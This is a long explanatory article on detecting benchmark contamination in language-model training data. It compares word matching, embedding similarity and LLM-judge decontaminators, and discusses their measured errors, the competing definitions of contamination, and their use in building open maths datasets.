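# Language models as judges of benchmark contamination in training data, and how reliable they are

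## What contamination is and why word matching misses some of it

Developers train a large language model on an enormous body of text, then test it on benchmarks, which are published sets of questions with known answers. They want the score to predict how well the model will answer new questions. Contamination is the presence in the training data of benchmark items or texts that reveal them. A model trained on the answers can score well by recalling them, in which case the score overstates its ability. Decontamination is finding and removing this material from the training data.

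For years developers checked for contamination by searching for strings of words that the training data and the benchmark share. This search is fast and finds copies, but it misses reworded questions. So since 2023 some developers have used a second language model, called an LLM judge, to read a training text alongside a benchmark item and decide whether the text gives the item away. How much to trust that verdict depends partly on the judge and partly on what should count as giving a question away, which people have not yet agreed on.

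### How a test question gets into training data

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls before noon. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 26. The simplest way for this question to enter a model's training data is through a copy on the web. A teacher might paste it into an online worksheet that a crawler then collects, or a pupil might post it to a homework forum from memory, in different words.

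Translation is another way for benchmark items to enter training data, and now a major one. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a training corpus machine-translated across 36 languages, warns that translated benchmark items can evade text-overlap checks and still inflate scores. The team decontaminated the English documents for its own training comparison before translating them, but did not decontaminate the corpus it released.

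Developers also train on text that other models write, which can contaminate training data without anyone copying test problems on purpose. A model asked for ten thousand arithmetic exercises may return a lightly reworded benchmark problem because the original was in its own training data. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found reworded test problems in a programming dataset written by a model.

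Training data can contain the source material for a test even when the questions never leak. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genomics test written from published case reports, which appear in ordinary web crawls.

A data-side check searches the training data for benchmark items. Most outsiders do not have that data, and *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination* (Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024) points out that every search method then fails. Outsiders can still run a model-side check, which tests the finished model, for instance by giving it half a test question and seeing whether it supplies the rest. Another model-side check, described in *Excess Separability* (2026), compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's items in their published order with the probability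 it assigns to shuffled orders. A higher probability for the published order shows that the model trained on the benchmark file. This comparison cannot detect items that were reworded or that appeared one at a time in the training data.

### Matching words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and n-gram overlap is the oldest data-side check still in wide use. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set n at 13. They put all text in lower case, stripped the punctuation and split it at the spaces. Then they looked for any 13-word run that a training document shared with a test item. Where they found one, they cut it out along with a 200-character window around it, threw away any leftover piece shorter than 200 characters, and dropped the document altogether if it had fallen into more than ten pieces. They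 ignored runs that matched more than ten training documents, since most of these were stock phrases or legal boilerplate. (A test question that eleven websites had copied would enjoy the same exemption.)

The baker question has 20 words, and so eight 13-word runs: words 1 to 13, words 2 to 14, and so on up to words 8 to 20. Now change one word:

"A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls apiece and sells 70 rolls before noon. How many rolls are left?"

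All eight runs include the ninth word, which was "each", so the two versions share none of them. The longest stretch they share is the eleven words from "and" to "left", two short of the limit. The rule therefore keeps the document, including the question.

For GPT-4, OpenAI matched characters instead. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company removed all spaces and symbols, drew three random 50-character strings from each test item, and flagged the item if any of the three appeared in the training data. It then rescored the model without the flagged items. Without spaces and symbols, the baker question is 76 characters long, and every 50-character string in it contains the word "each", so the same swap prevents a match here too. OpenAI listed small differences between texts as a cause of missed matches.

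A longer item needs a few changes to escape word matching. Yang and colleagues reword a problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs, taken from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. They replace "lay" with "produce" and breakfast with a morning meal, and the new text escapes a check for shared 10-word sequences, which is stricter than GPT-3's check.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates, which are texts that differ in wording from a test item but teach what is needed to solve it. When they ran the published matching rules over the pairs they had confirmed, the rules missed most of them. For CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, GPT-3's rule removed 6.09% of the pairs and GPT-4's removed 6.52%. For MBPP, a set of short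 Python tasks, the figures were 0.10% and 0.27%.

These figures may understate how well word matching works. The Olmo team had already used it to filter the data, which may have removed some of the easily detected pairs before the search began. The definition is also broad. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems shared only an algorithm and had quite different statements, so no one would expect a string search to match them. But about 15% of the pairs were near-verbatim restatements, more than twice the share that either rule removed.

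Word matching can also flag items that aren't contaminated. Brown and colleagues found that their check flagged over 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks, but in every match they inspected, the training data contained only the passage and none of the questions or answers. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports the same difficulty with a 100-billion-token web corpus, where some benchmark questions overlapped heavily with texts that may or may not have revealed the answer. In multiple-choice tests, the answer options alone can produce a match. Yang and colleagues show two unrelated algebra questions with identical options, such as "True, True" and "False, False". Including the option letters, the two questions share twelve words in a row, enough to count as a match under a 10-word rule.

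Later variants measure the degree of overlap instead of giving a yes or no. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta calculated what share of an item's tokens (words or pieces of words) fell inside 8-grams that also occurred in the training data. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, this method flagged so many questions that Meta could not estimate the effect of contamination on the score.

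Researchers still use the 13-word rule. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applied it to 630 million rows of web text, removed 0.13% of them, and concluded that a model trained on the rest could not have memorized the test items. That conclusion is fair for verbatim copies, but the one-word baker example shows why it does not extend to rewordings. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says the rule persists because it is simple and easy to run at scale.

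### Comparing vectors

The other older method tries to compare meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its training pushes texts of similar meaning towards similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For u = (1, 2, 2) and v = (2, 1, 2), the sum is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and each length is 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. Vectors that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1, and unrelated ones have a cosine near 0. The check flags every pair whose cosine exceeds a threshold.

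Replacing "each" with "apiece" barely changes the question's vector, so this method easily finds the reworded question about the baker. A translation is harder to find, because only an embedding model trained on both languages will give the German and English versions similar vectors.

The main weakness is the similarity threshold, because the suitable value differs by subject. Yang and colleagues plotted the similarities among different questions within single subjects of MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. Abstract algebra questions resemble one another closely, presumably because they use the same few terms, while sociology questions vary more. A threshold of 0.8 suits algebra but makes reworded sociology questions hard to find. A threshold of 0.4 wrongly flags many distinct algebra questions as copies of each other.

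Even within one field, cosine similarity alone doesn't reliably separate duplicates from other pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues collected verdicts on about 128,000 pairs, using programming problems and a newer embedding model. Fewer than 1% of pairs with a cosine below about 0.35 were duplicates. The rate rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8. A cutoff of 0.8 would therefore still flag many pairs that aren't duplicates, and it would miss all the duplicates that score lower.

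### Retrieve, then judge

Most judge-based checks still use embedding search, but only for candidate retrieval. The search ranks the training texts by their cosine similarity to a benchmark item and keeps the nearest few. A language model then reads each of these texts alongside the item and returns a verdict. The search only has to include the contaminated texts among those it keeps, because the model separates them from the clean ones. Yang and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 as the "LLM decontaminator".

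The shortlist is needed because judging every pair would take too long. Spiesberger and colleagues compared each test item with about 350 million texts. For the 468 CodeForces problems, that makes about 164 billion pairs, which would take a judge five years at a thousand verdicts a second. An embedding model processes each text only once, and comparing two of the resulting vectors takes only a short multiplication. Taking 100 close matches per problem from each of five datasets leaves 234,000 pairs, which the judge could get through in about four minutes at the same speed.

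Embedding takes a lot of compute. The team needed about two days on eight H100 processors to embed 260 gigabytes, and covered only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

Some pipelines filter retrieved pairs before sending them to the judge. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes NVIDIA's pipeline, which sends a pair only if its cosine similarity is at least 0.75 or the training text contains at least half of the question's word runs. Filtering saves money, but a duplicate below both thresholds goes into training without being judged.

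### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless text that the check flags, and a false negative is a contaminated text that it lets through. Spiesberger and colleagues provide a convenient set of counts. They trained a small open model to imitate their larger judge and tried it on 512 pairs, each made up of a CodeForces problem and a training text:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
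| Duplicate | 107 | 21 |
| Not a duplicate | 3 | 381 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are contaminated, which is 107 / (107 + 3), or 97.3%. Recall is the share of contaminated texts that the check finds, which is 107 / (107 + 21), or 83.6%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.899. A check that flagged everything would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 25% and its F1 only 0.4. The larger judge supplied the "true" labels in this table, so the scores measure agreement between two models and don't reflect any errors they share.

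Precision also depends on the share of candidates that are duplicates, which was a quarter of these 512 pairs. If the same classifier checked 100,000 candidates of which only 100 were duplicates, it would find about 84 of them. At three false alarms per 384 harmless texts, it would also flag about 780 others, so nine out of ten flags would be wrong.

The judge cannot recover contaminated texts that retrieval misses, so retrieval limits the pipeline's recall. If retrieval shortlists 80% of the contaminated texts and the judge recognizes 84% of those, the whole pipeline finds 67%, but a study that tests only the judge will report 84%.

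The choice of harmless texts matters as much as their number. Telling the baker question from a soup recipe proves little about a judge. A better trial uses hard negatives, which are harmless texts that closely resemble a benchmark item. Here is one: "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls before noon. What do they bring in at 40 cents a roll?" GPT-3's rule would flag this text because it shares fifteen words in a row with the test item, even though its answer, 28 dollars, doesn't reveal the test item's answer.

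Tu and colleagues write that filtering too hard harms the model, while filtering too little inflates its scores. Brown and colleagues at first deleted any document with a single match, and so lost whole books over one quoted line. Losing a few pages hardly matters in a web-scale corpus, but it may matter in a small, expensive set of worked solutions.

When a developer instead removes flagged items from the test, false positives can leave a small, unrepresentative set. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, only 6–7% of the items passed the GPT-3 check, and the model scored about a fifth lower on them than on the full set. Brown and colleagues thought the lower score was more likely due to the remaining items being unlike the rest than to contamination.

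False negatives are harder to see. The score rises, and nothing in the score shows why.

### The same question, or only the same topic

All these counts presuppose agreement on what a contaminated text is, and the literature does not agree. Training texts lie at different distances from the baker:

| Relation to the test item | Training text |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls before noon. How many rolls are left? |
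| Same question, reworded or translated | Ein Bäcker füllt 12 Bleche mit je 8 Brötchen und verkauft bis Mittag 70 davon. Wie viele bleiben übrig? |
| Same question, new numbers | A baker fills 9 trays with 10 rolls each and sells 35 rolls before noon. How many rolls are left? |
| Same method | A theatre has 15 rows of 20 seats and has sold 240 tickets. How many seats are empty? |
| Same topic | Bakers let rolls rise on the tray before they go into the oven. |

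Few researchers now dispute that the first two rows count as contamination. Angulo and colleagues test such cases by asking whether keeping the benchmark out of the corpus would have prevented the exposure. It would have for a paraphrase or a translation, so they class both with exact copies.

Disagreement about what counts as contamination begins when a training problem has the same structure as a test problem but different numbers. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K test problem about the ages of Emil, his father and his brother, and a training problem with the same structure about Diane, Alex and Allison. They worried that a model might memorize the solution pattern and fail on anything else, but they did not decide whether such a pair counts as contamination. One can reasonably argue that it doesn't, since people learn arithmetic by practicing the same kind of problem with new numbers.

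Angulo and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that deleting data will not solve. They recommend that developers also test the model on altered versions of the items and publish the difference in scores. However, a score can drop on altered items for reasons unrelated to contamination. In experiments with addition problems, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues found that some wordings of the same sum were harder for a model than others, and that longer numbers were much harder than short ones.

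Spiesberger and colleagues go one row further down the table and count a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, a training exercise in listing all the elements two lists share counts as a duplicate of a test item about whether they share any, because the harder task contains the easier one. The reverse does not hold, since an exercise that covers only part of a test item does not count.

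*DCR* (2025) adopts one of the broadest definitions of contamination, which at its widest level includes content that is only "closely related" to the benchmark. In its example, the test sentence names Donald Trump as the 47th president, and the training sentence reports that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election. Under this definition, ordinary news articles in the training data would contaminate any benchmark on current affairs.

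Some evidence bears on whether text that only shares a topic with a benchmark item should count as contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate corpus texts with the highest cosine similarity to benchmark items. Accuracy on MBPP rose from 46.4% to 48.8%, within the margin of error. It barely changed on a set of murder mysteries and fell from 36.9% to 22.9% on logic puzzles. At least in this one small model, training on related text did not measurably improve accuracy on reasoning tasks. Results could well differ on a test of facts, where a related sentence may contain the answer.

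## The LLM decontaminator of 2023

Yang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began with an attack. They found a way to disguise a whole benchmark so that it passed the usual checks, and measured how much a model gains from training on the disguised version. Then they built a judge to catch such texts, tested it, and ran it on public training sets. They scored the judge on texts produced by the attack, which affects how to read the scores.

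### Rewording a test until the check passes it

The attack needs a strong language model, such as GPT-4, and an existing contamination check, such as a search for shared 10-word runs. For each benchmark item, the procedure is:

1. Ask the model to reword the item.
2. Run the check on the original and the rewording.
3. If the check finds no match, keep the rewording and go on to the next item.
4. If it finds a match, ask for another rewording and count the retry.
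5. Once the retries exceed a fixed limit, give up on the item and leave its place empty.

The model picks its words with some randomness, so a repeated request gives a different text.

The prompts allowed much more than swapping synonyms. For MMLU, the model could not repeat more than five words in a row, and the prompt suggested replacing a lone number with a sentence. For HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short Python tasks, the limit was three words. The model was told to rename the variables, invent new input and output examples, and turn one kind of loop into another, and it could also insert commands that do nothing. It was also told to use a different algorithm if feasible, which leaves little in common with the original except the task.

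Translation was the other disguise. The team put MMLU into Chinese and HumanEval into five other programming languages.

### What a model gains from a reworded test

The team then fine-tuned Meta's open models on the results, using Llama 2 for MMLU and GSM8K and CodeLlama, its programming version, for HumanEval, and tested each model on the original items. Model names include the parameter count in billions, and the MMLU row is for the version with both a new question and new answer options.

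| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after training on the reworded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4 scored 67.0 on HumanEval at the time, and a small open model beat that score by training on test material that a 10-gram check would not flag.

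Training on translated test sets also raised scores, but by varying amounts. Llama 2 13B scored 80.9 on the English MMLU after training on the Chinese version. It scored 93.7 when the team translated only the questions and left the options in English, perhaps because it could still recognize the correct options. CodeLlama 13B gained much less from training on C solutions to the Python tasks, rising from 36.0 to 48.2. It reached 67.1 after training on solutions in all five programming languages.

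These large effects followed heavy exposure to the reworded tests. The MMLU models were trained on the reworded test sixteen times, whereas a stray rewording in a web corpus may appear only once among billions of other texts. For MMLU and GSM8K, the two columns also come from different test conditions, since the original models saw five worked examples in the prompt and the fine-tuned ones saw none. That should, if anything, have favoured the original models. A more serious problem is that there was no comparison model trained on other questions in the same format, which would show how much of the gain came from practice with that kind of question. Practice seems unlikely to explain the whole 67-point jump on GSM8K, but it may explain some of it.

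*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that two models that read images as well as text, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, also scored higher on an original benchmark after training on a paraphrase of it.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with much smaller models in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 exact copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. But when the team reworded the problems, the contaminated models solved fewer than one in a thousand, no better than the clean models.

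Yang and colleagues trained on the rewording and tested on the original, the reverse of the 2026 experiment, but the contrast in results is most likely due to the models' ability. A tiny model can memorize a string of words without being able to recognize the same problem in other words. Llama 2 13B is almost forty times the size of the largest model in the 2026 experiment, and it could already handle paraphrase before anyone fine-tuned it. If that is right, reworded test items inflate the scores of capable models more, and those are the models whose scores people care about.

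### The detector

The detection algorithm is short:

```
flagged = empty list
for each benchmark item t:
    find the k training texts most similar to t
    for each of these texts c:
        put t and c into a fixed prompt and send it to the judge
        if the judge answers "True", add the pair (t, c) to flagged
```

The decontaminator measures similarity by comparing embeddings and uses GPT-4 or another strong model as the judge. The judge can answer only "True" or "False", where "True" means that the training text might be a rewording of the test item. A doubtful pair therefore gets the same label as a clear one.

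The outer loop runs over the benchmark, so the number of verdicts is k times the number of test items, regardless of the training set's size. With k = 1, checking HumanEval takes 164 calls to GPT-4.

The loop also limits what the detector can find. If a training set contains five rewordings of one test item and k is 1, the judge is shown only one of them, and the other four stay in the data. One hit per test item is enough to estimate how much of a benchmark has leaked, but not to clean a training set. NVIDIA's *LLM-based data decontamination*, a guide to the company's own implementation, tells users who want to clean their data to swap the two sets, so that the search finds the nearest test items for each training text. The cost of running the judge then grows with the size of the training set.

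### Two hundred pairs

To compare their judge with older checks, the team built 200 pairs of texts for each of three MMLU subjects. Half the pairs joined a test item to its rewording, and half joined two items at random. They did the same with translations and with exact copies. For the two embedding checks they set the similarity threshold at 0.5. These are the F1 scores on items reworded in English:

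| Check | Abstract algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-word runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding similarity, ordinary model | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| Embedding similarity, multilingual model | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| LLM judge | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

On exact copies the judge scored 1 in every subject, and on Chinese translations between 0.950 and 0.990.

An F1 of 0.94 here means that the judge missed about 11 of the 100 reworded sociology items, not six. Yang and colleagues write that the judge gave no false positives, so its precision was 1 and F1 = 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall. Solving for R gives F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.94 / 1.06, or about 0.887. As a check, 89 hits, 11 misses and no false positives give an F1 of 178 / 189, or about 0.94.

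The judge did better on code. On HumanEval it scored 0.995 for reworded Python, 0.974 for C and 0.980 for JavaScript. If it gave no false positives there either, it missed one, five and four items out of a hundred.

The zeros for 10-word runs are less informative than they look, because the rewording procedure discards any text in which the 10-gram check finds a match. The procedure did not select rewordings to get past GPT-4, the judge. A fairer comparison would have also used GPT-4's verdict to discard rewordings, and counted how often the procedure still produced one that GPT-4 missed.

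Embedding similarity also did better against the judge than the tool's announcement suggests. *Catch me if you can!*, the blog post in which the team's research group, LMSYS, presented the work, reports that the judge had the highest F1 scores "in all cases". In the paper's results, however, one embedding model or the other beat the judge in four of the six comparisons on reworded or translated MMLU items. Neither embedding model did well throughout. The ordinary one failed on Chinese, with scores of 0.179, 0.020 and 0, and the multilingual one failed on English rewordings of history questions. A developer doesn't know in advance how test items in the data have been altered, so the judge's consistency matters more than a few hundredths of F1.

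Some of the judge's apparent misses may also be faults in the test. If a rewording accidentally changed the meaning of a question, "False" was the right verdict, and the scoring counted it as an error. This does happen. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, had a language model rewrite maths problems and kept those that an LLM judge accepted as equivalent. A second judge, from another company, then accepted only 86% of them. (Using similar models to reword and to judge carries a further risk, that the two share the same blind spots.)

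### The missing hard negatives

Two sociology questions chosen at random will usually be about different things, which makes them an easy negative. Some of the random pairs could still mislead simpler checks. On exact copies of US history items, the 10-gram check had an F1 of 0.816. If it caught all 100 copies, that score implies about 45 false alarms among the 100 random pairs. Many history questions evidently share stock wording, but this didn't mislead the judge.

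Zero false alarms in 100 random pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, since a judge with that error rate would still make no mistakes on 100 pairs one time in twenty. But in actual use, the retrieval step gives the judge the training texts that most resemble the test item, not random ones. When a training set is clean, all of these texts are look-alikes, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how often the judge wrongly flags them.

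Such a trial needs look-alikes whose status is certain. For example, changing "sells 70 rolls" to "sells all but 70 rolls" in the baker question from the previous section barely alters the text, but changes the answer from 26 to 70. Habibullah and colleagues made thousands of such look-alikes without relying on a language model. Their program makes a minimal change to a formula in a maths problem, then searches for a number at which the old and new formulas give different values. Finding such a number proves that the problem has changed. The researchers checked 20 sampled records by hand, and all 20 were correct.

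Their work also shows a risk in the retrieval step, which the 200 pairs did not test because the judge received them already matched. In MathNet-Retrieve, the benchmark they studied, an embedding model has to find the reworded version of a maths problem among 117,088 documents, which include three near-misses for every problem. On the hardest level, an off-the-shelf embedding model ranked the true rewording first for almost none of the 15,000 problems, and among the first five for only 4%. The near-misses rank higher because they keep the original wording.

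In this situation, a detector that retrieves one text per item would show its judge a near-miss. The judge would correctly answer "False", and the detector would count the item as clean even though the training data contained a rewording of it. MathNet-Retrieve's rewordings are deliberately hard to recognize, so this is close to a worst case. The same embedding model ranked the right problem first 85% of the time on real olympiad problems that different countries had printed in different languages, with no near-misses included.

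### What the judge found in real training sets

The team ran the detector on eleven combinations of training set and benchmark, six of which are shown below. The last column is the number of flagged items divided by the number of training texts.

| Training set | Benchmark | Items flagged | Share of the benchmark | Share of the training set, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack, 4 GB subset | HumanEval | 31 of 164 | 18.9% | 0.006% |
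| CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 21 of 164 | 12.8% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama, 16 GB subset | HumanEval | 14 of 164 | 8.5% | 0.001% |
| MathInstruct | MATH | 769 of 5,000 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| MATH training set | MATH | 79 of 5,000 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| FLAN, worked-reasoning part | MMLU | 76 of 14,042 | 0.5% | 0.04% |

Yang and colleagues report contamination as a percentage of the benchmark. They found that 12.8% of HumanEval, about an eighth, has a counterpart in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by OpenAI's Davinci-003 model. Only about one in a thousand of the CodeAlpaca exercises is affected. The share of the benchmark is the right measure for test scores, because a model that has practised an eighth of the items could gain up to an eighth of the marks. Someone deciding whether to clean the data would use the share of the training set instead, since cleaning would remove very few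 exercises.

The scans covered only a small fraction of the big code collections. According to LMSYS, StarCoder-Data contains 783 GB of code, of which the team searched 2.4 GB and found counterparts of 26 HumanEval items. The tool's instructions, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, include an example script that takes the first 500,000 Python files. Searching the rest could only increase the share of HumanEval found to have leaked.

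Some of these finds are plainly rewordings. The MATH test set includes "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and the training set includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The answer to both is 81. The benchmark's creators had put the same problem in both sets.

Other examples are hardly reworded. The one from StarCoder-Data is a bug-finding exercise based on a HumanEval task about cube numbers, and it repeats the task description, including the misspelling "ingeger". StarCoder's developers had already removed files containing HumanEval's task descriptions or solutions. This file adds a remark in the middle of the description, so a search for the exact text would miss it, but a search for shared 10-word runs would find it. All four examples from MathInstruct copy the MATH problem word for word and add a request to solve it with a program. The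 reported totals include both such copies and true rewordings, so readers can't tell from them how many leaks only a judge could have found.

The MMLU examples stray in the other direction. In one, the test question asks what "nuclear family" means and offers four definitions. The flagged training text asks for a definition and supplies a paragraph about parents and children. This question is broader and its answer reveals the answer to the test question, but it is a rewording only in a loose sense.

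No one published hand-checked labels for these finds, so the best available test is whether other searches agree. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched 60 GB of The Stack without a language model. They slid a window along the code to find the 500 passages closest in spelling to each reference solution, then compared the structure of the programs with a tool that universities use to detect plagiarism. They found perfect matches for 31 of the 164 HumanEval solutions, the same number that GPT-4 had flagged. The equal counts do not confirm GPT-4's findings, because the two sets of 31 may overlap only in part. The two teams searched different amounts of data, and Riddell's team looked for matching solutions while the other compared whole texts.

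In a closer replication, NVIDIA applied the same method, again with k = 1, to the MATH training set, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the judge. It compared the set with the MATH test and two small competition tests, and flagged 705 of the 5,070 test items, or 13.9%. The two small tests contain only 70 items, so at least 635 of the flagged items came from the MATH test. Yang and colleagues had flagged 79, about an eighth as many, in what should be the same pair of datasets.

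The judge, the prompt or the embedding model could explain the difference between the two counts, and without human labels there is no way to tell which count is closer to the truth. Either one pipeline missed hundreds of leaks or the other raised hundreds of false alarms, unless the two judges applied different standards. A published contamination rate therefore means little unless the judge and its prompt are also reported. Some later users did not rely on the judge alone. Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025), for example, followed it with manual inspection in *OpenMathInstruct-2*.

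### A leak, or a beginner's exercise

The example that Yang and colleagues chose from CodeAlpaca shows how hard it can be even for a person to judge contamination. HumanEval asks for a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, and its reference solution is one line, `return sum(range(n + 1))`. The CodeAlpaca exercise reads "Create a code that summation of all numbers between 1 to n", and its solution is a loop that adds the numbers one at a time.

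This exercise is a rewording by the team's definition. The two tasks are the same, and the loop would pass HumanEval's tests if it had the right function name. Training on the exercise therefore exposes a model to a solution to the test item.

But adding the numbers from 1 to n is among the first things any programming course teaches. Davinci-003 could have produced the exercise without having seen HumanEval, and nothing in the wording or the code points to a common source. Angulo and colleagues count an exposure as contamination only if keeping the benchmark out of the corpus would have prevented it. By that test, this exercise probably isn't contamination, and neither is another find, a program for the Fibonacci numbers in a dataset called Evol-Instruct-Code.

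Other matches are harder to explain as coincidence. One HumanEval task is to add up the character codes of the capital letters in a string, and a set of generated Python exercises contains the same task. Few textbooks would include it. A match is stronger evidence of copying when the task is unusual, but a judge that compares only meanings ignores how unusual the task is.

One could argue that a text's origin doesn't matter if the text raises the score. Riddell and colleagues have evidence on this from MBPP, the other set of short Python tasks. StarCoderBase, which was trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of the tasks whose solutions they had found there and 33.8% of the rest. The matched tasks were not simply easier, since CodeGen-NL, a similar-sized model not trained on The Stack, solved only 11.5% of them, against 19.6% of all the tasks. But the matches included chance resemblances. Their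 structural comparison gave a perfect score to a function that counts numbers at or below zero when matching it to a solution that counts numbers at or above zero.

Exposure to common code doesn't always help, either. One MBPP task is to compute the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) + …. Similar solutions appeared at least ten times in StarCoderBase's training data, but the model still wrote a loop that adds up every number below n, much like the CodeAlpaca exercise.

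It seems best to treat the sum from 1 to n as an overlap that affects the score without being a leak. Deleting it from the training data would be harmless, but deleting every exercise of this kind would remove the basics of programming. The problem is more with HumanEval, which includes tasks so ordinary that any large collection of code would contain them.

### When only the numbers differ

The pair of GSM8K problems about ages raises a different difficulty. In the test problem, Emil is 19, and at 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the training problem, Diane is 16, and at 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. The answer to each is the sum of the other two people's present ages.

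The two problems differ in their numbers, names and sentence order, though Yang and colleagues say that only the numbers differ. Both are solved the same way. If the person is n years old now and T at the later date, the older relative is now T + n and the younger one is n − T/2, so their ages add up to 2n + T/2. For Emil that is 38 + 12 = 50, and for Diane 32 + 15 = 47. A model could memorize "double the present age and add half the later one" and get Emil's problem right without working out either relative's age.

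String matching can partly deal with such twins if it ignores the numbers. *TinyGSM* (2023), which used GPT-3.5 to write 11 million school maths questions, deleted all numbers and punctuation before looking for 13-word runs shared with the GSM8K test. It found 22 matches. With 8-word runs, it found about 38,000. The longest run shared by the Emil and Diane problems is "what is the sum of the ages of", which is eight words. The 13-word setting would miss the pair, and the 8-word setting would catch it along with any other problem that uses that phrase.

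Whether it is worth detecting a twin of a test item, such as the same problem with new numbers, depends on how much the twin helps a model, and the evidence is mixed. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, small models that had memorized MATH solutions gained no advantage once the numbers in the problems changed. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) tested leading models of its day on GSM8K problems with new names and numbers. Scores varied even when only the names changed, and varied more when the numbers did. Most models also did better on the original problems than on typical variants, possibly because the originals had contaminated their training data. Both results suggest that a twin helps a model less than the test item itself.

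*DICE* (2024) supports the opposite view. In its experiments, models fine-tuned on data resembling GSM8K improved far more on similar benchmarks than on other maths tests, even when such data made up only a small part of the training set. This suggests that training on problems of the same type inflates a score as a measure of general mathematical ability, though not necessarily as a measure of skill at GSM8K-style problems. The Diane problem also comes from GSM8K's own training set, so developers who train on it are using the benchmark as its makers intended.

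The error rate that Yang and colleagues didn't measure depends on whether problems that differ only in their numbers count as contamination, because an embedding search brings up such pairs. Habibullah and colleagues treat a small edit that changes the problem as creating a different problem, so under their definition a flag on the Diane problem would be a false positive. *DICE* treats data of the same type as contamination, which would make the same flag correct. Someone has to choose a definition and write it into the judge's prompt before anyone can count the judge's mistakes on such pairs.

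## Judges in the making of open maths and science training sets

The 2023 tool was mainly a way to audit data that other people had collected. Over the next two years, several teams made the method a step in building open training sets. They gathered or generated questions, had a judge compare them with the tests they planned to report results on, and deleted the matches before training. *MegaMath* (2025) instead filtered its maths corpus of 371 billion tokens using exact 13-gram matches with 12 benchmarks, which removed about 0.01% of the documents.

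### Half a million imitations of MATH

Later datasets followed the approach of OpenMathInstruct-2, which NVIDIA released in 2024. Toshniwal and colleagues started with the training questions of MATH and GSM8K. They gave these to Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open model, and asked for new problems similar to or inspired by them. From about 7,400 MATH questions they got 569,000 new ones, or about 77 for each original.

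Generating new problems from training questions can contaminate a dataset even if the model has never seen the test. Some MATH training questions are rewordings of test questions, so a model asked for a problem similar to one of them may produce another rewording.

The team checked the new questions against four tests: GSM8K, MATH, and two American school competitions, the 2023 AMC (40 problems) and the 2024 AIME (30 problems). For each new question, they retrieved the five nearest test items and showed the judge each pair in both orders. If any of the ten answers was "True", they deleted the new question.

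Llama 3.1 405B, which wrote the questions, also judged them. It flagged about 50,000 of the 569,000 questions, or 9%. Nearly all the losses were among the questions modelled on MATH, whose worked solutions fell from 9.9 million to 8.9 million. The questions modelled on GSM8K had about 2.1 million solutions both before and after.

The team prompted the judge to ignore names and minor changes in word order. Two questions counted as the same if their wording was very similar and they had the same answer, "without considering the solution process". Most problems that differ only in their numbers therefore don't count as the same. The Diane problem, for example, would stay in the data, because its answer is 47 and Emil's is 50. In one similar pair that the team let stand, one question asks how many ways the letters of GAMMAS can be arranged (180) and the other asks the same about DETAIL (720).

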